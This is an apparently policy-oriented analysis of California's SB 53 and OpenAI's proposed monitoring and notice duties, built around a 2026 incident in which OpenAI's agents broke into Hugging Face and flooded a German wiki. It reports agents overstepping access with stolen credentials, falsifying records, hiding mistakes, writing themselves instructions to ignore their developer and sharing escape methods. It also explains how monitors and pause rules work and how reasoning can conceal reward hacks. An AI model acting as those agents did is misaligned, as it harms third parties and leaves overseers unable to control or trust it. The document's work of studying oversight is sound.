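In July 2025, legislators considered a draft of SB 53 that defined three of its four categories more broadly than the final law does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from that month sets out the draft's definitions.

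| Kind of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights, or their modification or theft | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
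| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July draft would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion as a loss of control, though OpenAI could still have disputed that label. Agents took over at least one of Hugging Face's servers completely and copied private code, and it would be difficult to argue that this did not damage the company's property rights. OpenAI's position on deception would also have been weaker without the risk condition.

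Amendments had narrowed the bill by early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis lists the changes and attributes them to opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry associations, still opposed the amended bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported it.

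Other cuts in the same period affected what the state and the public can learn about unreleased models. The July draft required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the amendments replaced this with the confidential summaries to Cal OES. They also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener still defends the outcome, and told KQED that he and the governor had worked to produce a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign", though he does not consider the work finished.

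Some of the broader wording remains in a separate chapter of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers. There, a breach involving model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. But that definition only helps decide which employees are protected, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. It does not require the company to report anything.

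### The state's finding

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the reporting portal had received anything. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which condition the incident failed to meet.

Bauer-Kahan then offered a list of possible thresholds: the computing power used in training, the company's spending, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Snow neither confirmed nor corrected it. The list is not quite right, because a frontier developer of any financial size must report incidents, and the deception category requires no injury or damage. If the harm requirement kept SB 53 from applying, the legislature would need to rewrite the definition of an incident, but that would not help if the models fell short on computing power. Anthropic's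 witness, Kyla Guru, told the same hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their findings, so the evidence about falsified records was not yet public. Cal OES gave no sign of a different view afterward. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

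This is sensible as a general principle, because a state office that received a report on every phishing attempt and stolen laptop at an AI company would struggle to find the important ones. But it does not explain why this incident should be left out. The company's own models carried out the attack, and the company did not know about it until it was over. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. By that standard, a report on the first publicly confirmed case of its kind would be among the most useful the state could receive.

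Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of the definition for a similar reason. To decide whether an event is reportable, the developer must first establish whether the model was deceptive and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An investigation is usually supposed to answer those questions, but at present the developer answers them alone, before the state has seen anything. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on simpler signs, such as an unexpected ability in a dangerous field or a failure of safety measures. They would also require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when no harm follows.

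Snow told lawmakers that Cal OES was reviewing the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. His office had also briefed frontier developers on their existing duties since the incidents. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027. However, it directs the department to review only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, not that of a critical safety incident. Neither Cal OES nor the department can change that definition without an act of the legislature.

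### What a report would have told the state

Even if the intrusion had qualified, the required report would have been brief. It would have had to give the date, the reasons the event counted as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena list the questions such a report would leave open, such as how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen similar behavior before, and when it plans to resume testing. In its voluntary August report, OpenAI answered many of these questions in far more detail than SB 53 would have required.

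A report might not have arrived any sooner, either. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, so the 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. If the 15 days had started on 5 July, when OpenAI found agents in control of its package store, the deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If they had started with the security alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

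Mandatory reporting helps more when a company would otherwise say nothing. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say. Arnold and Llerena write that voluntary disclosure brings extra scrutiny to companies that cooperate, which gives others a reason to stay quiet.

Only one of OpenAI's warnings, the sighting in late May, came early enough for a 15-day reporting deadline to expire before the attack. By then agents had reached the internet without permission but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. Even the broader draft of July 2025 might not have required OpenAI to report that sighting.

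## What a legal duty to monitor would add

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their safety practices and all frontier developers to report certain incidents after discovering them. OpenAI's August request would add a duty to look for danger as it develops. A company could meet both existing duties without anyone reviewing what its models do during a training run, unless it had promised to do so.

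### Why a reporting duty needs someone to look

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the law does not specify whether a developer counts as having discovered something it should have noticed. If two companies' models both start using stolen passwords during training, a company that reviews its models' activity and finds the problem may have to file a report that leads to an investigation, while a company that never checks has nothing to file. A reporting duty alone therefore leaves the careless company better off until an outsider notices. If the law also required monitoring, failing to check would be a violation.

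OpenAI's own records suggest that signs of misbehavior can go unread for months. After the July intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of millions of model runs, and its chronology now starts on 20 April, 82 days before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, disclosed six more cases of misbehavior, which OpenAI said it had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, date the earliest case to the previous October. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice it.

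The legislature could instead start the 15 days when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident. That would be easier to draft, but a court would have to decide after the harm how much monitoring had been reasonable, and developers would not know the answer in advance. An explicit duty would avoid that uncertainty, as long as the legislature can define what monitoring it requires.

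### The parts of a monitoring rule

The monitoring request that Engadget quotes is one sentence long, but a statute would have to settle at least eight points. The table compares the August request with OpenAI's later statements about its own practices and the rules it wants, taken from its technical report and Lehane's September post.

| Point to settle | August request | OpenAI's later statements |
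|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Not specified | Federal rules should cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories |
| Models covered | Frontier models | Federal rules should depend on what a model can do |
| Activities covered | Training and evaluation | OpenAI aims to monitor all work in which a model has tools |
| Behavior to look for | Conduct that could defeat a third party's security and compromise its confidential information | Misalignment in general |
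| Who must be told | Not specified | Affected organizations, in writing; federal authorities for other serious incidents |
| When work must stop | Not specified | OpenAI staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
| Records | Not specified | No specific proposal |
| Who checks | Not specified | Developers should show that their safeguards work |

If the duty fell only on large frontier developers, it could miss a heavily funded newcomer. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year to determine which developers are large, and a company can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training before it sells anything. Extending the duty to every frontier developer would solve this, but the legislature would also have to extend the civil penalties, which now apply only to large developers.

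Taken literally, "training" includes the early text-prediction stage. A rule that required monitoring only when a model works with tools could leave that stage out with little loss. It would also cover internal use, which is a gap in the proposal, because an engineer's coding assistant has tools whether or not anyone is training or testing it.

OpenAI's monitors already look for much more than break-ins. The technical report lists deception, cheating, removal of data, evasion of safeguards, sabotage and destructive acts. A broad legal definition of the behavior to be monitored would therefore require little new monitoring from OpenAI, though other companies might have more to build.

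The rule on who must be told would have to start with people inside the company, because the responders' findings of 27 June did not reach the leaders in charge in time. A statute could require that serious alerts reach someone with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts.

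Deciding what to report to the state is harder. If developers sent Cal OES every alert, most would be false alarms, but if they sent only confirmed incidents, it would learn of them late. Developers could instead regularly report the number of serious alerts and how staff resolved them, using the confidential channel for internal-use summaries.

The rule on stopping work probably matters most. In June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI now expects the teams that receive a page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also building a system to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

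Whether this rule would have stopped the test on 27 June depends on the meaning of "false positive". The alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network. If a false positive is an inaccurate alert, the staff would have had to pause. If it is an alert about something harmless, they could have decided that scanning was normal in a hacking test and continued. A statute that copied OpenAI's rule would need to define the term and say whether the 30-minute limit should apply to every developer, because a developer with different equipment might need a different limit.

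SB 53 has no provision on keeping records of what models do. Investigators need these records to reconstruct an incident, and may need them long afterward, as the October case shows. The records also have to be stored where the model can't change them, since OpenAI's agents sometimes falsified theirs.

Finally, someone would have to check that developers were complying. Nobody routinely inspects developers under SB 53, so the state would usually learn of a lapse in monitoring only after an incident exposed it. Lehane wrote that developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", but he did not say to whom. An auditor could stage misbehavior in a test environment and see whether the monitors caught it and the staff responded. OpenAI says it is adding automated tests of its own controls, which an auditor could build on.

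### Models below the computing threshold

The August request concerned "frontier models under training", which SB 53's definition of a frontier model may not cover. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier developer more broadly, as someone who has used or intends to use that much computing power, so the developer is covered from the first day of training.

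Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, using 0.8 × 10^26 for text prediction and then 0.7 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. On a literal reading, the model becomes a frontier model only when the total reaches 10^26, about 29% of the way through reinforcement learning. Until then, it could be running code and using tools while no one has a legal duty to monitor it. This gap would not exist if text prediction alone used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because the model would pass the threshold before it began to act.

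A reasonable argument against the literal reading is that SB 53 describes a frontier developer as someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if a model can be a frontier model before its training ends. A court might accept this argument. The legislature could avoid the dispute by applying the monitoring duty to any model the developer intends to train past the threshold.

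A bigger problem emerged in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on X reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so these models are not frontier models under the law. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

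Anthropic is a frontier developer if even one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but SB 53 ties its duties to individual models. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below that threshold or report a critical safety incident involving one, and a monitoring duty in the August wording would not cover such models either. Kaplan's figures suggest that the non-frontier model in Anthropic's own incidents was not very unusual. If the research model that carried out most of the attack at Hugging Face was also below the threshold, the amendment OpenAI requested would not have required anyone to monitor it.

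The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned soon after the law passed that more efficient training could produce riskier models below the threshold. It gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below the threshold although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. The legislature also stated in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day need a separate law.

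Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but each reduction would bring in more companies, and efficiency gains would soon make the new threshold too high. Rules based on capability, which Lehane prefers, fit the danger better. But under such rules, a developer would have to run a hacking test to find out whether the law required it to monitor hacking tests. The law could avoid this by presuming that a new model is at least as capable as the developer's previous one until tests show otherwise.

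Another option is to cover every general-purpose model that a frontier developer trains or tests with tools, whatever its size. This would be simple to apply and would have covered the research model, but it would still miss a company that reached the frontier without ever using 10^26 operations.

When California's Department of Technology reviews these definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training begins if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on intended computing power lets developers tell in advance, but outsiders cannot easily check a company's intentions.

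### Promises that developers write for themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer can already bind itself to monitoring by promising it in its own frontier AI framework, but such a promise can be very general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, says the company has measures to monitor for potential safety incidents, which may come to light through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It does not commit OpenAI to monitoring any particular training run or test, or to stopping one after an alert.

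Under the framework, OpenAI also assesses risks mainly for models it has released. It assesses internal models only "in some cases", to address the risk of a model getting around oversight. The research model was internal, and OpenAI had not promised to use its reasoning monitors on tests, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI broke this framework by running ExploitGym without those monitors.

After the intrusion, OpenAI made more specific commitments, including the 30-minute rule, in a technical report and blog posts. These commitments become binding under SB 53 only if OpenAI adds them to its framework, although a false statement about managing catastrophic risk could still break the law. OpenAI can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies material changes.

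Two complaints by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, show how hard it is to hold a company to its own rules. The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated as a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model at that risk level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

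OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release, and Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

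The September complaint concerned the newer framework, which describes four categories of risk, including loss of control, and three tiers of severity for most of them. Forlini reported that the Midas Project found OpenAI had assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

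The September complaint looks stronger. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of such assessments when they release a new frontier model. If OpenAI made these assessments, it should have published summaries, and if it made none, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI's best defense is probably that it promises in the framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory.

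Both disputes depend on qualifications that OpenAI wrote. Developers who write their own commitments have a reason to keep them vague, because that leaves less to violate. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it. A duty in the statute would at least be the same for every developer, and a company couldn't remove it by editing its own document. Companies could still dispute the meaning of words such as "serious".

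Self-written rules let a company improve its monitoring within weeks, while the legislature may need a year to change one sentence of a law. The law could combine a legal duty with self-written rules by requiring monitoring and setting minimum conditions for coverage, alerts and stopping work, while leaving the technical methods to each company's framework. A simpler amendment would add monitoring to the list of ten subjects that a framework must discuss. But that would only require companies to describe their monitoring, and a company could comply by explaining that it monitors very little.

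California is also trying to enforce something like a monitoring duty through older laws. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

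The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, though an unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another statute. A court has yet to test the allegations. If the state wins, developers will have good reason to monitor their models, but they will have to use a judgment about one company's failures to work out what the law requires.

### Written notice to affected organizations

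In his September post, Lehane called for requiring companies to give prompt written notice to any organization whose security controls their models get around without permission during development or evaluation. The duty would apply only if the model also materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organization's protected systems or confidential information.

The notice duty is broader than the August request in one respect. It would cover a model that wiped another company's database without reading it, an act that might fall outside the August definition of a serious incident. The duty is narrower in another respect, because it applies only if the model succeeded, while monitoring would also cover conduct that could lead to a breach. Unlike most of SB 53's reporting categories, it doesn't depend on death, injury or a billion dollars in damage.

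Lehane left "prompt" and "materially" undefined. The notice would go to the affected organization, which could then change its passwords and look for intruders, but he did not propose sending a copy to California. He supported reporting other serious incidents to the federal government, and said OpenAI was still working out which incidents to include. He was right that monitoring must be connected to disclosure, because a company has to notice a break-in before it can notify the victim.

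### The Hugging Face timeline under the proposed rules

None of the July events was clearly reportable under SB 53, and the earlier ones fit its definitions even less. The table applies OpenAI's two proposals to the main events, reading the August definition narrowly and assuming the models count as frontier models.

| Date (2026) | Event | Would developers have to watch for it? | Would they have to notify anyone? |
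|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent in training uses an exposed Hugging Face access token to look for a file | Probably | Only if it reached something protected |
| 26 May | Agents use exposed tokens to create a repository and run an application on Hugging Face | Probably | Arguably, Hugging Face |
| 26 June to 5 July | Agents take control of OpenAI's own package store | Not under the definition, which concerns third parties | No |
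| 10 July | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | Yes | Probably not yet |
| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers | Yes | Yes, once OpenAI knew |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Already covered | Yes, and OpenAI did so that day |

The events in May are the best argument for having both duties. OpenAI found that its agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the breach. If monitors had caught this and OpenAI had told Hugging Face, the platform could have canceled the exposed tokens, searched for others, and known whose agents to suspect in July. Finding someone's token online does not give a person permission to use it, so OpenAI would be making a weak objection if it argued, as it might, that a token anyone can find is hardly a security control.

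A warning in May might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the May activity to the attack, and the July agents could have found other credentials. A warning would have helped only if Hugging Face had treated it as a sign of a wider problem.

The notice duty alone would have changed almost nothing in July. OpenAI's same-day warning would meet any definition of "prompt", but it came a week after the attack ended. The August request would have mattered more, because it would have covered the unmonitored tests in the days before the breach. Under the narrow definition, a developer watching only for threats to third parties could have set aside the alert of 27 June, the clearest warning OpenAI had, because it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network.

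### The German wiki

A less destructive incident is harder to fit into any of these rules. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. Agents first managed to write to it on 24 May and went on to make roughly 17,000 posts under thousands of names, sharing answers to timed research tasks and advice on escaping their restrictions. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages.

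Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI said nothing publicly until outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings on 4 September, 75 days after the first visits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* reported that two anonymous sources had told Reuters that OpenAI learned of the incident weeks before the news broke. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a matter for research publications and had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident.

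SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report when agents filled an abandoned wiki. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. Some posts described ways to make forbidden connections look permitted, which comes closer to deceiving a developer's controls than most of what happened in July. But it would be hard to argue that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

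OpenAI's August definition probably would not cover the wiki incident either. Wikis normally let visitors edit pages, so the agents may not have bypassed any security, and the published accounts do not mention confidential information. For the same reasons, OpenAI would not have owed the wiki written notice. The moderator could have spent weeks cleaning up after another company's agents without any right to know where they came from.

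Monitoring might still have caught the incident, because the agents were discussing escape methods they could have used against a better protected target. A duty to look for misalignment in general, which Lehane proposed five days after the researchers' report, would have covered it. A duty to give notice would need a different trigger, such as any substantial unauthorized effect on someone else's system. OpenAI said in September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways, so it was already doing more than its proposal would require.

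### The framework OpenAI promised

After the wiki report, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing misalignment, and it did so on 16 September. The framework is voluntary. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case, and that safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

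Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry lacked a common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI had made a similar claim about the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had already signed a European code with reporting deadlines for serious incidents.

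The framework covers far more than SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, and its results are public. The first six cases included models that hid mistakes, uploaded files to public websites, and wrote themselves instructions to ignore their developer's messages. Only one case clearly fits the August definition: a model searched public code for exposed access keys, which could have let it into other people's accounts. If California adopted the definition in its narrow form, OpenAI would disclose many kinds of behavior that the law did not require any developer to look for.

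OpenAI can change or abandon the framework, and no other developer has to follow it. Its deadlines are also loosest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. If a model deceived only its developer, the case could become public within six business days, while a case involving another organization would usually go to the slower track. A delay can be reasonable, for example to give the organization time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but that security and legal obligations may delay the details.

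## How monitoring during training and evaluation works

OpenAI described its own monitoring system on 18 August 2026, three days before it asked California to require monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how software screens a model's work, who receives an alert, and how long those people have before the company expects them to pause the work. The system was new and OpenAI was still extending it, so the description shows what one large developer thought it could do that month, and is weak evidence of what the whole industry could do.

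### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an agent is given a programming task during reinforcement learning. While working on it, the agent finds a password for a computer unrelated to the task and logs in. This example is invented, but the stages that follow are OpenAI's.

Monitoring starts with a chronological record of the run, which contains the agent's instructions, its written reasoning (often called its chain of thought), its tool commands and their results. Ordinary security tools keep separate logs of machine and network activity, and the alert of 27 June came from a tool of this type. If a network log shows that an agent connected to a forbidden computer, the record of the run may show why. OpenAI is adding more sensors to the machines that run agents, along with tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them.

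The first check happens while the model is still writing. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a huge number of intermediate calculations for each one. On every token, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which are small detectors that look for suspicious patterns in those calculations. Since the model has already done the calculations, this kind of check usually takes little enough extra computation to run on everything.

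If a classifier detects something, it passes the run to automated investigators, which are AI systems that use more computing power and look at more of the record. The hardest cases go to the most powerful investigators. Investigators need the whole sequence of actions because each step may look normal by itself. For example, programmers often open configuration files, but it is suspicious if an agent opens one, copies a password and then connects to an unrelated computer.

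OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, compares monitors given only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behavior. Reasoning is more useful when an action could be either an honest mistake or a deliberate choice. OpenAI uses both to monitor Astra.

Once the system flags the agent's login, OpenAI allows 30 minutes to send an alert and another 30 minutes for staff to rule out a real problem or pause the run. If the login looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. Remaining doubt is enough reason for them to pause the run, so they don't have to prove that the agent is dangerous.

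Up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause, on top of the time the software takes to detect the behavior. The procedure therefore works much better when it catches preparation for an attack, as the July intrusion shows. According to the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, an agent had prepared the file it would use against Hugging Face by 03:12 UTC on 11 July. It extracted the first secrets at 04:38, and by 05:04 stolen credentials were on the agents' message board. If the system had flagged the preparation at 03:12, responders could have taken the full hour and still had 26 minutes before the first secrets were extracted. If it had flagged only the theft, the credentials could have spread before the hour was up.

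In this procedure, people decide whether to pause. OpenAI uses a similar system to monitor customers' use of Astra, but there the software can stop the work automatically. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a user of ChatGPT or of Codex, the company's coding agent, may then have to review the action before continuing, while a task run through its programming interface simply stops.

The technical report describes plans for thresholds that staff would use after a pause to decide whether to contain the model immediately, correct the problem during the training run, or correct it before the next run. OpenAI also plans to specify who can approve a restart, such as the one on 7 July.

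### Which work OpenAI monitors

The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't depend on how much computing power went into training a model or whether OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the July attack as highly capable and similar in scale to Sol, so the rule would probably have covered it.

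The monitoring rule for Astra is wider. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring now covers every use of Astra as an agent, including employees' everyday use. OpenAI also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and restricted access at first even after a model passed.

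OpenAI's accounts of its monitoring before July differ in emphasis, but under both, the monitoring left out the hacking tests. On 18 August, the company said it had concentrated on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In its technical report of 26 August, it said it had focused on employees' coding "rather than research workloads".

OpenAI had judged risk by a model's abilities combined with its access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A hacking test may have seemed safer on that measure because its sandbox was supposed to isolate the model. But monitoring is most useful when containment fails, so a developer that monitors less because it trusts its sandbox loses its backup when it most needs one. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was more critical, telling Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring"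 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI paused the development of a model several times that summer, and the pauses overlapped. Pausing development is a much larger step than pausing one suspicious run.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Immediately after the incident | Some code execution returned fairly quickly under tighter limits, and OpenAI reviewed the remaining work case by case |
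| All training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 25 July | OpenAI moved the model family's parameters to restricted storage |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks after the incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | From 7 August | A significant amount was still on hold on 18 August |
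| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | On hold by 1 September | OpenAI described the hold as temporary |

OpenAI had difficulty stopping all work involving the research model's family. Its staff had reported by 23 July that this work was shut down, but on 29 July the company found and shut down another version. It is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or task. A legal duty to pause would be difficult to meet without similar tools, because a developer might not know about every run it had to stop.

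None of these pauses began with an alert under the new procedure. In its August post, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's abilities, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

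OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its largest run and judged for itself when it had met them. Under a law that copied only the alert procedure, particular runs would pause while staff investigated, but the developer would still decide when to restart them and whether a model had become too capable to keep training.

### What Google and Anthropic have published

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the monitoring of customers and the monitoring of Google's own models in separate sections. Customers are covered under "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement". The section on AI control, meaning measures that limit the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned, includes a part on monitoring and prevention. The report also assesses the risk of losing control of the model.

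A model's written reasoning may not show everything it does, and Google has found that a developer's training choices can make this problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google's analysis of a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same.

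The run was small and was not used in any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the result is still useful to lawmakers. If a law penalized developers for the number of alarming passages in their records, it would give them a reason to train models to write more innocent-looking reasoning, which would make the records less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

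Before OpenAI's summer pauses, Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities went beyond what the company could handle, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such a commitment depends on tests of what a model can do, whereas OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on what a model is doing at the time and can therefore apply to a model whose test results looked acceptable. A developer could adopt either policy without the other.

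### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its parameters. The company says the increase varies substantially between kinds of training and evaluation.

The effect on a whole training run is smaller, because part of the computing goes into adjusting the model's parameters. Suppose a run takes 1,000 hours of computing, with 600 for attempting tasks and 400 for adjusting parameters. If monitoring adds 20% to the 600 hours, the whole run grows by 120 hours, or 12%. Monitoring would add nothing to the early text-prediction stage.

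Screening in stages probably keeps the figure this low. If an automated investigator used as much computing power as the run it examined, investigating every run would double the cost of running the models. If the classifiers sent only 5% of runs to an investigator, the investigations would add 5%. Complying with a law that required a thorough AI review of every run could therefore cost several times as much as OpenAI's system, and the extra reviews would mostly cover runs in which nothing had gone wrong.

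The 20% overhead excludes the responders' time and the stronger sandboxes, and OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At a 20% overhead, a developer would spend that much on monitoring once the monitored inference had cost $20 million to $75 million. Large developers can easily exceed that, so savings on investigations may not cover the cost of monitoring. The better argument for monitoring is that it could prevent harm to other organizations, whose losses aren't included in the developer's computing costs.

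### Why most alarms would be false

Dangerous runs are probably rare, so even a very accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a developer records one million runs, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

The monitor catches 9 or 10 of the dangerous runs, or 9.5 on average. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless runs, which is about 1,000. Staff receive about 1,010 alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 is real:

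True share of alarms = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Catching more of the dangerous runs hardly changes this, because there are only 10 to catch. Reducing the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags makes a large difference.

| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms, on average | True share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
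| 0.001% | About 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

This is another reason to use automated investigators. If they dismissed 95% of the 1,000 false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, people would see about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones. That ratio is far better, but the investigators would also wrongly dismiss about 0.5 dangerous runs on average.

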